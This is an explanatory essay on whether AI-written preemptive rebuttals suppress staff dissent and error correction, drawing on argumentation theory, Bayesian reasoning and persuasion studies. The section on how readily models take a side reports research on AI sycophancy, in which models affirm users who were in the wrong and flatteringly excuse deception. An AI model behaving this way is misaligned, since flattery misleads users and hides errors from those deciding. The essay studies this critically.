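# Whether AI that answers every objection in advance weakens organizational dissent and error correction

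## What does it mean for an AI to answer every objection in advance?

A preemptive rebuttal answers an objection before anyone has raised it. Lawyers and politicians have long used this device, which rhetoricians call prolepsis. AI systems built on large language models can now produce such rebuttals in bulk. A manager who asks one for a recommendation can also get answers to two or three dozen criticisms that colleagues might make. Organizations rely on those colleagues to catch mistakes, as when an engineer doubts a figure, a nurse questions a dose, or a board appoints someone to attack a plan before it votes. It is an open question whether people still catch errors this way when the plan already includes answers to their objections.

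*Prolepsis*, a reference entry from the French national research center (CNRS), describes a two-part structure in which the speaker evokes the opponent's position and then refutes it. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, in a chapter of Ribeiro's *Rhetoric and Argumentation in the Beginning of the XXIst Century* (2009), treated prolepsis as a compressed conversation. Ordinarily one person argues, another objects, and the first replies. A preemptive rebuttal combines all three moves into one, and the other person never takes a turn. Walton's example is a sentence reporting that a climate scientist, whose funding does not come from industries with money at stake, doubts that carbon emissions cause climate change. The writer includes the clause about funding because a reader might suspect bias.

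Walton also worked out how a writer could find objections to answer. Common types of argument come with standard critical questions. For an appeal to an expert, the questions include whether the person is really an expert, works in the right field, is trustworthy, and agrees with other experts. The writer goes through the list, picks the most damaging question, and answers it within the argument. To find objections outside the list, the writer reviews the usual counterarguments and judges which ones fit the debate. Walton saw no way to anticipate every objection with these methods, or even all the most powerful ones, because finding some of them requires knowing the particular case.

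Suppose a firm runs two warehouses and is considering closing one. Its managers ask an AI system for an analysis. The system recommends closure and uses the firm's records to answer 25 objections, including that the remaining warehouse will run out of room in December, that some customers will wait longer, and that experienced staff will quit. A shift supervisor at the remaining warehouse knows that its loading dock floods for a few days every spring. No document mentions the flooding, because the crews send the trucks to the warehouse that would close until it ends.

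The 25 objections may even include the right question, "What if the remaining site goes out of service?", since it is an obvious one to ask about any plan to rely on a single building. The system would answer it from the maintenance records, which show no closures, so the answer would be wrong even though the records support it well.

### Three other ways to treat an objection

The worry about December shows how a preemptive rebuttal differs from other ways of presenting a choice. A one-sided case for closure would leave the worry out. Ellerman (2025), in *Devil's Advocacy Within Organisations*, accused development agencies of giving clients this kind of uniform advice, without any conflicting ideas that might confuse them. Ellerman, a former adviser to the World Bank's chief economist, prefers an options paper that presents the best alternatives, ideally through people who favor them. Such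 a paper, like a plain list of pros and cons, would include the worry about December and let the reader weigh it. A preemptive rebuttal includes the worry and then answers it by pointing out that last December's stock would have filled 80 percent of the remaining floor. It resembles a balanced list because it includes the other side, but it resolves every item in favor of closure.

An AI can answer objections in advance without trying to trick the reader. *Addressing Anticipated Countermoves as a Form of Strategic Manoeuvring* (2006) says that writers can do this to test their own position critically or to give it the strongest possible defense. A system would be testing its position if it tried to answer the December worry, failed, and changed its recommendation, but defending it if it began with closure and looked for replies. The finished text could be much the same in both cases.

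Answering objections also differs from honestly stating what remains unknown, for example that nobody had inspected the docks or talked to the shift crews. As an example of what can happen without such admissions, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) cites the Chilcot Inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq War, which found that officials had presented the intelligence on weapons of mass destruction with unjustified certainty. A careful analyst would both answer objections and admit what is unknown. But 25 answers are no substitute for that admission, since each addresses a question that some person or system thought to ask.

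### Why AI changes an old practice

Staff have always prepared answers to their critics, but if a good written reply takes an analyst half an hour, 25 take more than twelve hours. So people wrote replies to the four or five objections they feared most and let the others come up in the meeting. Readers could guess from that choice where the staff felt vulnerable. A language model drafts all 25 replies in minutes and answers the trivial objections as fluently as the dangerous ones, so the replies no longer give readers that clue.

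Walton had hoped for a technology that would advise arguers which replies to build into their arguments. Current models go far beyond his lists of critical questions, but someone still has to give them the facts of the particular case, such as the flooded dock.

Human criticism has not become easier to produce at the same rate as rebuttals. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that formal teams of critics take time to set up and that organizations often lack the resources for them, so its handbook offers quick techniques that people can apply to their own work. The handbook's more deliberate exercises can still take several hours. A firm that once had the resources for only a few rebuttals and a few critics can now produce as many rebuttals as it wants, but with no more critics than before.

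### From a flaw to a correction

Error correction takes four steps: someone notices a flaw, someone voices it, someone with the power to change the plan hears it, and the organization acts. Rebuttals prepared in advance could help or hurt at each step. The best descriptions of these steps come from hospitals and concern people speaking up to other people, so what follows about AI is inferred from that work.

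Dixon-Woods, Aveling and colleagues (2022), in *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, interviewed 165 staff at three hospitals in two countries. They found that people must first recognize something as a concern and then judge that they could or should voice it. Habit interferes with recognition. One senior leader described a clinician who had found the hospital's process for requesting blood oddly loose on arrival, and who said that after a while people accept how things work. The warehouse crew has probably come to accept the flood in the same way. An analysis that calls the remaining dock reliable might startle the supervisor into seeing the problem, but it might also persuade the supervisor that someone has already looked into it.

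Uncertainty can keep people silent at the second step. A member of staff told Dixon-Woods and colleagues about watching a doctor insert a chest drain while the patient seemed to be in excruciating pain. The witness had never inserted one and, despite suspecting that the doctor was doing it wrong, said nothing. People in the study wanted good evidence and a feeling that they were qualified to judge before they spoke up. Twenty-five sourced replies plausibly make those conditions harder to meet, because the supervisor now has to wonder whether the replies already cover the point and whether it would survive a similar answer. But the interviewees generally found it easier to raise faults in a system than faults in a colleague's conduct, so a wet dock, which is nobody's misconduct, may be easier to mention. Contradicting a machine may also feel less rude than contradicting a human analyst, though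 a manager who has already endorsed the machine's report can take it just as personally.

When people speak up, someone also has to listen. Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno, in *The Voice Cultivation Process*, followed a health care team for 31 months and recorded 208 ideas that people voiced to those above them. Those in authority rejected most of the ideas at first, but 49 that had seemed to fail were later implemented. *Voice is not enough* (Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues, 2024) lists the common reasons for the early rejections. Receivers thought an idea unimportant or unworkable, did not understand other people's work, wanted to protect the duties of higher-ranking roles, or did not want to give those roles new duties. A list of answered objections gives receivers another easy way to misunderstand a concern. The manager hears "the dock floods," finds the numbered reply about the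 site going out of service, and points the supervisor to it. The reply answers a related but different question, yet both of them may consider the matter settled.

*Middle manager responses to hospital co-workers' unprofessional behaviours* offers a model of how people respond to the complaints they hear. Managers who receive a complaint about a colleague first ask whether it is genuine. They then consider whether it rests on facts or values, and frequent repetition makes them more likely to act. By those standards the supervisor has a decent case, since a flood is a fact and this one comes every year. But the case is weak on proof, because the records that the AI system cites show no sign of the flood.

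Acting on an idea also takes time. Satterstrom and colleagues found that the 49 surviving ideas took 41 to 74 weeks to go from first mention to implementation. A firm that gives up its second lease in ten weeks can't wait that long for persistence to succeed. However, the system wrote its analysis in minutes and can revise it as quickly. If a manager accepts the point about the dock, the system can rework the costs the same afternoon, whereas a team that had spent two months on its report might resist starting again.

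### Who objects, and what they add

A devil's advocate is a person or system assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever they believe about it. The title comes from the Catholic Church, where an official called the Promoter of the Faith had to prepare all possible arguments against making a candidate a saint (Burtsell, 1907, *Advocatus Diaboli*). The case could not proceed until his doubts had received satisfactory answers (Fanning, 1911, *Promotor Fidei*). Under John Paul II's 1983 reform, *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, the Promoter presides over the theologians' meeting and has no listed duty to oppose the candidate.

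*Devil's Advocate*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that before that reform the Promoter opposed the claims of the candidate's patrons. One party wrote the objections and another had to satisfy them. In the warehouse analysis, a single system writes the objections, answers them, and decides when an answer is good enough.

A devil's advocate mainly adds new arguments. Given the same files as the AI system, the advocate can question the assumptions about growth or ask why the analysis compares closure only with keeping both sites, when subletting half of one might be better than either. Ellerman considers this search for the best alternative central to the role. But the advocate has no special access to facts, and would learn of the flood only by asking someone who works there. The advocate can also gather objections from people too cautious to raise them alone. Ellerman has had doubts about making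 the role official. In a 1998 internal World Bank paper, written as an exercise in devil's advocacy, he predicted that "Official Dissent would soon be no dissent at all", but his later article supports a protected role that rotates among staff.

A red team attacks a plan or analysis from outside the group that made it. The UK Ministry of Defence says the aim is to subject an organization's plans, ideas and assumptions to "rigorous analysis and challenge." Like a devil's advocate, a red team brings arguments, but its brief can include a wider search for information, so it may also find facts, depending on where it looks. It will find nothing in the maintenance log, and if it visits the warehouse in September, it will find the dock dry.

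An ordinary dissenter is a staff member who sincerely disagrees without having been assigned to disagree, which makes the disagreement authentic dissent. Research on work uses the term employee voice for raising a concern or suggestion when silence is an option. These dissenters are often the only source of new facts. Satterstrom and colleagues report the argument that frontline staff bring critical information that leaders further from daily operations may have missed. The shift supervisor could easily lose every argument with the AI system about leases or demand, but the fact about the dock would still decide the matter.

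An objector can also make others think again, even with a poor objection. Ellerman traces the idea to Socrates, who compared himself to a gadfly stirring a sluggish horse, and to John Stuart Mill, who thought that debate disturbs "the deep slumber of a decided opinion." If the supervisor says only that the closure feels rushed, a manager may still go to the dock and ask around. A printed objection with its answer underneath can convey the argument but seems less likely to prompt that visit. Experiments comparing assigned critics with sincere ones offer evidence on how much this effect depends on the critic believing the objection.

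### Three predictions

One prediction is that staff who see objections already answered will assume that theirs is among them or would fare no better, and keep quiet. Research on groupthink and on the fear of speaking up gives further reasons to expect this. Ellerman describes a similar danger with human critics, where other staff may feel relieved of the duty to criticize in public once there is an official devil's advocate. An AI that appears to have done the criticizing could have the same effect, though this is only an analogy.

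A rival prediction is that dissent will shift to harder and better objections, because the AI has already answered the routine ones, leaving time in the meeting for the rest. The supervisor reads all 25 replies, sees that none of them mentions water, and realizes for the first time that head office does not know about it. On this view, the list shows what the firm has considered, which makes the gaps easier to spot.

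The remaining prediction is that dissent becomes less necessary, because a system that had to answer 25 objections has repaired its analysis along the way. Suppose an ordinary analysis contains ten flaws and the staff catch six, so four get through. If answering objections cuts the flaws to five, the staff need to catch only one to let the same number through, so their catch rate can fall from 60 percent to 20 percent without leaving the firm worse off. This assumes that all flaws are equal, which they are not. Testing the analysis against the firm's own documents removes only the errors those documents can reveal, so it would miss the flood.

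No known experiment has randomly assigned teams to receive the same analysis with or without rebuttals and then measured dissent inside a working organization. Counting objections would not be enough, because people may raise fewer of them either when the analysis is better or when the rebuttals discourage them from speaking. To tell these apart, researchers would have to know beforehand what was wrong with the plan, for instance by planting errors in it, and then see which ones survived. Some planted errors would have to be ones that only a person on the loading dock could know about, since the rebuttals might improve the plan on paper and still keep the dock supervisor quiet.

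## Should a full set of rebuttals make a reader more confident?

A manager receives a plan with a reply to every objection she can think of, and she has no time to check the replies. Whether this should make her more confident in the plan depends mostly on how often the same writer could have produced an equally complete set of replies for a bad plan. However, according to a recent argument in philosophy, a trusted speaker can weaken a later objection just by predicting it. If that argument works, the quality of the replies hardly matters.

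### Predicting an objection without answering it

The argument comes from Endre Begby's *Evidential Preemption* (2021) and concerns statements of the form "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p." One of Begby's examples, which Butzer (2024) discusses in *Against Evidential Preemption*, is a 2015 remark by the television commentator Bill O'Reilly. He said that wages had fallen under President Obama, that Obama would blame the recession he had inherited, and that the real causes were automation and the high cost of doing business. O'Reilly told his audience to expect the recession explanation but gave no argument against it.

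Begby's reasoning runs roughly as follows, where p is the speaker's claim and q is the predicted counterevidence:

1. A hearer who has good reason to believe p on a speaker's word also has good reason to trust the speaker's assessment of all the evidence on p.
2. A speaker who adds "others will tell you q" is reporting part of that assessment, namely that q is misleading or that the speaker has already allowed for it.
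3. So, without some separate reason for doubt, the hearer cannot accept p on the speaker's word and refuse the warning about q.
4. So when q turns up, the hearer need not revise the belief in p by much.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, which is harder to deny than it looks. A patient who thinks a doctor has read only half the trials of a drug has little reason to take the doctor's word that the drug is safe. Begby calls abuse of the tactic "epistemic grooming", but he also thinks honest speakers can use it to guide people with limited knowledge through complicated evidence.

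He also gives a Bayesian version. Other things being equal, evidence moves a belief more when it is surprising, and a warning makes it less surprising. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a hearer gives p a probability of 0.60 and is 95 percent sure that q will come up. At least 0.55 of that 0.60 must lie in cases where q comes up, so hearing q cannot push the belief below 0.55/0.95, or about 0.58. If the hearer had thought q only 50 percent likely, the same belief could have fallen as far as 0.20.

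### Kelly's and Butzer's objections

In *Can prejudiced beliefs be rational?* (2024), which Butzer quotes at length, Thomas Kelly imagines two experts, Smith and Jones, each ready to warn a listener against the other. A coin toss decides which expert the listener meets first. If the first expert's warning neutralizes the second's testimony, the listener's belief depends on the coin toss, which Kelly finds close to absurd. He connects the case with the commutativity of evidence, the principle that the order in which evidence arrives doesn't affect what it is reasonable to believe.

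In his reply, also from 2024, Begby agrees that preemption fails in the coin-toss case and that it adds nothing when the hearer already knows which expert is better. But he has a "hunch" that commutativity breaks down for evidence about other evidence, such as a warning. He also still thinks Smith's warning protects p when the hearer has well-founded trust in Smith and knows nothing about Jones, because without it the hearer might have to give weight to Jones, who seems sincere and credible.

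Butzer thinks the dispute about order is a distraction, because saying "others may have told you q, but I say p" would have the same effect after the listener has heard q. He objects instead that the warning itself gives the listener a reason to doubt p. One believes a stranger in the street who says it is 2 p.m., but should trust the stranger less if he adds that other people may say it is 4 p.m. Similarly, a passerby gains nothing by predicting disagreement about a Supreme Court decision. A professor of constitutional law who makes the same prediction can give a listener reason to ignore the pundits, but the professor's expertise was already reason enough to discount them, and the warning does nothing against an equally eminent colleague.

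This also answers the Bayesian version. Butzer accepts that a predicted objection should change the hearer's confidence little when it arrives, but the hearer should already have become less confident on learning that the objection existed. In Begby's remaining case, Smith is a known expert and Jones is not, so the reduction may be small, but it should still happen when the hearer is warned. Any force preemption seems to have therefore comes from prior evidence that the speaker is more reliable than the people who will disagree.

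Butzer seems right about the main point, but his account is incomplete. A hearer who learns that Smith knows about q and still believes p has learned that Smith did not reach p in ignorance of q, which is useful if such ignorance was a real possibility. Butzer allows that speakers may use such remarks to present themselves as experts who have surveyed the whole field, but he replies that merely knowing that others disagree does not make anyone an expert. How much that knowledge matters surely depends on whether q could have changed the speaker's mind.

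### When the warning comes with an argument

O'Reilly gave his viewers only a prediction. SFU's *Evidential Preemption*, a notice from Begby's university, describes his paper's subject as undercutting opposing views without offering an additional argument, evidence or proof. An AI analysis does offer an additional argument, often with figures from the firm's records.

The reader no longer has to rely on trust alone, because she can open the records and check whether the figures are there and whether they answer the objection. If she doesn't check, she is in nearly the same position as O'Reilly's audience, but with a longer text. She may also be worse off than Begby's hearer, because his first step assumes that the speaker has seen a large and representative sample of the evidence. An AI system that has read only the firm's documents may not have seen such a sample, as in the case of the flooded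 dock.

Butzer's point that a warning is bad news needs some adjustment for objections generated by a language model. When a cautious colleague volunteers a problem that the reader had not thought of, the reader should become less confident, then regain confidence to the extent that the colleague's reply is good. But a language model can find 25 objections to almost any plan, good or bad, so any loss of confidence should depend on the content of the objections much more than on their number.

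On Butzer's account, when a member of staff later raises an objection that is already on the list, the reader has counted it once and should not count it again in full. But if that person has read the printed reply and still objects, the reader learns that someone who knows the work finds the reply inadequate. The analysis could not have allowed for this new evidence. An objection missing from the list keeps all its force, because Begby's argument protects a claim only against counterevidence that the speaker predicted or can be trusted to have weighed.

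### How often would a bad plan get the same replies?

A full set of rebuttals might still be a sign of quality. If people who defend bad plans usually can't answer every objection, a full set is good evidence that a plan is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the writer produces a full set for sound plans compared with unsound ones.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 plans reaching a board are sound, so that a reader who knows nothing else should put the probability at 0.60. A human analyst manages a full set of replies for 95 percent of sound plans and 30 percent of unsound ones, because some objections to a bad plan have no good answer and the analyst runs out of time or nerve. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a plan with a full set is sound is

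(0.95 × 0.60) / (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40) = 0.57 / 0.69 = 0.83.

Now suppose that an AI system does equally well for sound plans but also produces a full set for 90 percent of unsound ones. The probability becomes

(0.95 × 0.60) / (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.57 / 0.93 = 0.61.

The same calculation in numbers of plans shows where the difference comes from:

| Writer | Sound plans with a full set | Unsound plans with a full set | Share of full sets that belong to sound plans |
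|---|---|---|---|
| Human analyst | 57 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 57 of 69 (83%) |
| AI system | 57 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 57 of 93 (61%) |

Even if the two sets of replies match word for word, the analyst's should raise the reader's confidence by 23 percentage points and the AI's by about one. A reader who judges the AI's replies as she learned to judge human analysts' replies will put the probability that a plan is sound at 0.83, when it should be 0.61. She will expect about 16 of the 93 plans that the AI defends in full to be unsound, but 36 are.

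She also loses a useful warning. The analyst leaves at least one objection unanswered on 31 plans in 100, and only three of those are sound, so the reader's confidence in such a plan should drop to about 0.10. The AI leaves an objection unanswered on only seven plans, three of them sound, so she will seldom see this warning from the AI, and when she does, her confidence should drop only to 0.43.

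The rates are invented, and the result is sensitive to the second one. If the AI system conceded often enough that it produced a full set of rebuttals for only 40 percent of unsound plans, a full set would justify a probability of 0.78. If the system only got better at arguing, a full set would be weaker evidence that a plan is sound, because the system could defend more of the bad ones. A system that repaired the plan while answering objections would raise the starting probability of 0.60, but the reader would need a separate reason to believe in the repairs.

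### How readily models take a side

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter their users, gives some idea of the second rate. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The most useful figure here comes from 2,000 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51 percent of cases. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, including pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

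Bayes' rule also requires the rate at which the models affirm people who were in the right, which those posts do not show. If that rate were 95 percent, affirmation would raise a probability of 0.60 to 0.74, so it would still be some evidence. But nobody had asked the models to defend the users. A manager who tells a system to answer every objection to her plan is asking for a defense, which would very likely raise the rate at which it affirms bad plans. That rate could be lower, however, because business plans contain more that a model can check than personal quarrels do, and because the models in the study, including GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, are well behind current ones.

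A reader probably could not tell from the prose whether a system was sycophantic. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as objective at the same rate. The models seldom told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language. When one user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, the reply called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship "beyond material or financial contribution." The researchers also found that telling a model to begin its answer with the words "wait a minute" made it more critical. How often a model affirms its users therefore depends partly on its instructions, which the reader of a finished analysis usually does not see.

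Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, found a related pattern in research. They had 26 models propose hypotheses from the puzzles behind recent preprints, and 6,749 of the preprints' authors rated the hypotheses. A separate classifier counted null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect or difference. Human scientists propose these infrequently, and every model proposed them even less often. This is probably because scientists seldom publish null results, so the models' training data contained few of them.

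Bao and colleagues also used models to judge ideas, which is closer to telling a manager that her plan is bad than offering a null hypothesis is. Three models scored the ideas that the scientists had rated, and their scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale regardless of the idea. Explicitly encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely spread the scores out, and no model's scores correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any dimension. When a judge gives nearly everything a fairly good mark, its approval hardly separates good ideas from bad ones, as with the AI system in the Bayes example. This need not be permanent, since a small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings picked the more novel of two biology ideas 69 percent of the time, while the standard automated judges did little better than chance.

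### The clever arguer

The replies may still contain good evidence, even if their number proves nothing. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, describes a clever arguer hired to sell a box that might contain a diamond. The arguer may say only true things but can choose which, and mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The stamp is real evidence, but it is filtered, meaning that someone selected it because it supports a conclusion. A buyer who adds up such signs without allowing for the ones the arguer left out will end up believing whatever the arguer is paid to say.

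In the discussion under the post, Yudkowsky said the buyer's belief should start at 0.5, rise with each point the arguer makes, and drop sharply when the arguer says "Therefore", because the buyer then knows no more points are coming. Another participant, Tom Breton, asked about an arguer who must make a fixed number of points and can easily do so. An AI system whose user has asked for 25 replies is in a similar position. It will stop at 25 whether the plan is good or bad, so the reader learns almost nothing from where it stops.

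A reader can still learn something from the quality of the rebuttals. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, studied how listeners should allow for a speaker's hidden agenda. In the weak evidence effect, a feeble argument for a claim lowers a listener's belief in it, because the listener assumes that a motivated speaker would have used a better one. If the reply to the most dangerous objection is thin, the reader therefore has reason to suspect that the records held nothing stronger. To notice this, she has to know which objection is the most dangerous and judge the reply by its content rather than its fluency.

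The reader learns far more by checking the replies. Suppose that, for each of the 93 plans the AI defended in full, the reader traces a few important replies to their sources, and that the replies survive this check for 80 percent of the sound plans and 30 percent of the unsound ones. If the replies survive, the probability that the plan is sound rises from 0.61 to 0.81, nearly as high as the human analyst's full set made it without being read. If they fail, it falls to 0.31. These figures are also invented, but they show that the replies are useful as a list of claims to test. A reply that cites a page number is easier to test than a bare assurance, and in that respect an AI analysis can serve a diligent reader better than O'Reilly served his viewers.

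Checking what is on the page doesn't show a reader what is missing. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that a buyer can sometimes get the whole truth from a biased seller. This works when the seller can withhold facts but cannot lie about them, and the buyer assumes the worst about anything left out. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10 and the seller can prove it. A seller with a 10 will say so. Buyers then conclude that a silent seller has at most a 9, so a seller with a 9 speaks up too, and so on down the scale until silence means a 1. They also showed that when the buyer is less shrewd, competition between parties with opposed interests can bring out the facts.

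The result depends on the buyer knowing what there is to disclose. A manager who knows that every closure has costs can treat a missing cost estimate as a bad sign, but she cannot notice the omission of a hazard she has never heard of. The seller in the model also knows the quality of the goods, whereas an AI system may leave out a fact because nobody wrote it down. A second system arguing the opposite side from the same files would leave it out too.

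### Refusing to be persuaded

*Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted 2019), by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that a reader who can neither check the replies nor guess what they omit should often refuse to be persuaded. As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which were just as convincing, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories seemed equally well proved but contradicted one another. Since most of them had to be wrong, he concluded that his feeling of being convinced was worthless as evidence in ancient history, and he went back to believing the professors.

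He gives a Bayesian reason. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, a convincing argument is no evidence either way, and one should keep one's prior belief. In the earlier Bayes example, if the AI system had produced full sets of rebuttals for 95 percent of unsound plans, the same rate as for sound ones, the reader's confidence would have stayed at 0.60. A manager can also repeat Alexander's experiment in a few minutes by asking the same system for an equally full defense of the opposite plan. If both defenses persuade her, she has learned that her being persuaded is weak evidence on that subject.

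Alexander acknowledges that the policy blocks correct arguments along with false ones. He is glad that some people never acquire the habit, because only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. In an organization, the harm could be serious. A manager who has learned to nod at arguments and ignore them is safe from a glib AI analysis, but she will also ignore an engineer who has found a real error in the load calculations and can explain it only in terms she cannot follow.

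Alexander mostly limits his own use of the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and there is good reason to also exempt observations that someone can check in person. A capable writer can argue either side of most questions, but it is much harder to supply checkable observations for either side. A manager who gives no weight to 25 replies she cannot assess can still send someone to look at the loading dock when a supervisor says it floods.

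## Do rebuttals given in advance make readers accept more errors?

No known experiment has given people the same AI recommendation with and without replies to objections and then counted the errors they accepted. The closest evidence comes from studies of persuasion and studies of AI advice. Persuasion studies compare texts that answer objections with texts that don't, but they measure agreement, usually on a question with no correct answer. Studies of AI advice use questions with known answers, so they can show whether people follow wrong advice, but the AI gives reasons for its advice without answering objections.

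### Mentioning an objection and refuting it

Persuasion researchers call a message one-sided if it leaves out opposing arguments and two-sided if it discusses them. A two-sided message is nonrefutational if it only mentions those arguments and refutational if it also answers them, as the warehouse analysis does with the worry about December.

Raising an objection makes a message more persuasive only if the writer also answers it. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, which *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarizes, found that messages that answered objections were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, which don't mention objections, with an average correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies. Messages that mentioned objections without answering them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided ones, with a correlation of −0.05 across 65 studies.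 Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis had ranked the three kinds of message in the same order.

These effects are small. If half of all readers end up agreeing, a correlation of 0.08 corresponds to about 54 percent agreement among those who read the refutations and 46 percent among those who read the one-sided text. The effects also vary a great deal. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) combined all 107 studies and found an average difference of almost exactly zero, but that average is uninformative because it mixes messages that refute objections with messages that only mention them. The 95 percent prediction interval, the range where a new study's result should fall, ran from −0.277 to 0.273. Even for narrower comparisons, limited to one type of message or audience, 90 of the review's 93 intervals included both positive and negative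 values. A writer who adds refutations therefore can't count on persuading any particular group of readers.

O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 30 such choices, and only two had prediction intervals entirely above zero. One was a sales technique that briefly confuses the listener before restating the offer. The other was the amount of evidence, with an average correlation of 0.225, or about 61 percent agreement with more evidence against 39 percent with less. An AI analysis that includes 25 replies with figures from the firm's records also adds a lot of evidence. If it persuades a manager, the amount of material may contribute more to that than its answers to objections.

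Readers who think hard about a message are better protected against weak arguments. According to *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, strong arguments gain a larger advantage over weak ones when people scrutinize them, for instance because the topic affects them personally. The manager who will have to run the remaining warehouse may therefore separate good replies from bad ones better than a board member who reaches the plan late in a long agenda. But scrutiny can only detect weaknesses that are visible in the text, so it would not catch the mistaken reply about the site going out of service.

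### Inoculation against a colleague's objection

The persuasion studies above measure agreement with the message itself. William McGuire's inoculation theory, developed in the 1960s, deals with what happens when someone later argues the other side. McGuire compared persuasion to a virus. Exposure to a weakened counterargument can prepare people to resist the full-strength version, as long as the dose isn't strong enough to change their minds by itself. The treatment first creates a sense of threat, the feeling that one's opinion is vulnerable, which motivates people to defend it. Refutational preemption then presents a counterargument with its answer, which gives them material and practice for the defense.

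An AI analysis with numbered objections and replies already contains the second part. According to McGuire's theory, a manager who has read the reply about the site going out of service will resist the supervisor's later report of the flood more than if the analysis had left out that question.

More worryingly, the theory also predicts that refuting some arguments can make people resist others that the refutations never mention. A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains confirmed that treatments create resistance both to the arguments they refute and to different ones. If this "umbrella protection" extends to AI analyses, reading 25 refutations could make a manager resist a 26th objection that none of them addresses, even though a rational reader should give that objection its full weight.

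It is uncertain how well the theory fits this case. Classic inoculation protects an opinion a person already holds. Compton, Ivanov and Hester (2022), in *New Directions for Inoculation Theory and Affect Research*, distinguish it from therapeutic inoculation, which targets people who already hold a different opinion. A manager who already wanted to close the warehouse before opening the file fits the classic case, while an undecided manager has to be persuaded first. An analysis that calmly answers every worry may also create little sense of threat, which is half of the treatment. The supervisor is also reporting something that happened, which should be harder to resist than an argument about policy, but the report loses that advantage if the manager treats it as one more argument.

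### When the AI is wrong

A persuasive text helps readers when it is correct, so agreement alone cannot show harm. Researchers who study AI advice look for overreliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's output when it is incorrect, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Researchers need to count these separately, because a person who accepts everything will appear to have good judgment whenever the AI is right.

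In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 320 people in eight groups. Half judged from a short table of facts whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half judged whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also read an explanation it had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 judgments and learned after each one whether it was correct.

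The explanations made no measurable difference to accuracy, but they did affect how often people followed the AI. People who read neutral explanations followed it significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. The somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar effect that fell just short of significance, and the effect tapered off with the extreme ones. Marusich and colleagues had expected reliance to keep rising with persuasiveness. Having a written reason at all seems to have mattered more than how persuasive it was. But the extreme explanations also contained exaggerated and manipulative language that readers may have distrusted, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that language from the effect of persuasiveness.

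People can follow a mostly correct AI more often without getting more answers right if much of the increase comes when the AI is wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that this had happened. GPT-4o was right about 70 percent of the time on these tasks. If explanations led people to follow an AI with that record 3 percentage points more often when it was right and 7 points more often when it was wrong, they would gain 2.1 correct answers per 100 and lose as many. Marusich and colleagues also had newer models write explanations from the same prompts and, after comparing the texts, did not expect the newer ones to produce very different results.

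*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result for explanations. The researchers asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave its verdict on each car, and the researchers selected the cars so that the model was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants also read an explanation. Some saw two more verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the technical specifications.

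| What the researchers added | People followed correct advice | People overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Separate verdicts from photographs and specifications | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
| Separate verdicts, counting only cars where the two agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |

Explanations clearly increased acceptance of correct advice, while the drop in overriding wrong advice was small enough to be chance. Mishra and colleagues caution against reading this as appropriate reliance, because they found no detectable difference between the effects of explanations on following right and wrong advice. The estimate for wrong advice is also imprecise. The data are compatible with explanations having lowered the override rate from 40 percent to roughly 32, or raised it to roughly 44.

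Taken at face value, these figures suggest that explanations led people to accept slightly more of the AI's errors but make fewer mistakes overall. For every 100 cars, people who saw explanations accepted about 3.5 more correct verdicts and caught about 0.5 fewer errors. People did badly in this task when they trusted their own judgment. About two thirds of their overrides rejected correct advice, and even the group with the most help judged only 66.9 percent of the cars correctly, when accepting every verdict would have given them 75 percent.

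That is a fair argument for deferring to an AI that knows more than its reader, but it is weaker when an organization's staff know things the AI doesn't. The car buyers were amateurs with the same photographs and specifications as the model, so they had little to add beyond their own experience of cars. The shift supervisor has seen the flooded dock, which the AI doesn't know about. If a persuasive analysis makes the supervisor more deferential in general, the firm loses the one objection that could have improved the decision, even if it also avoids many poor ones.

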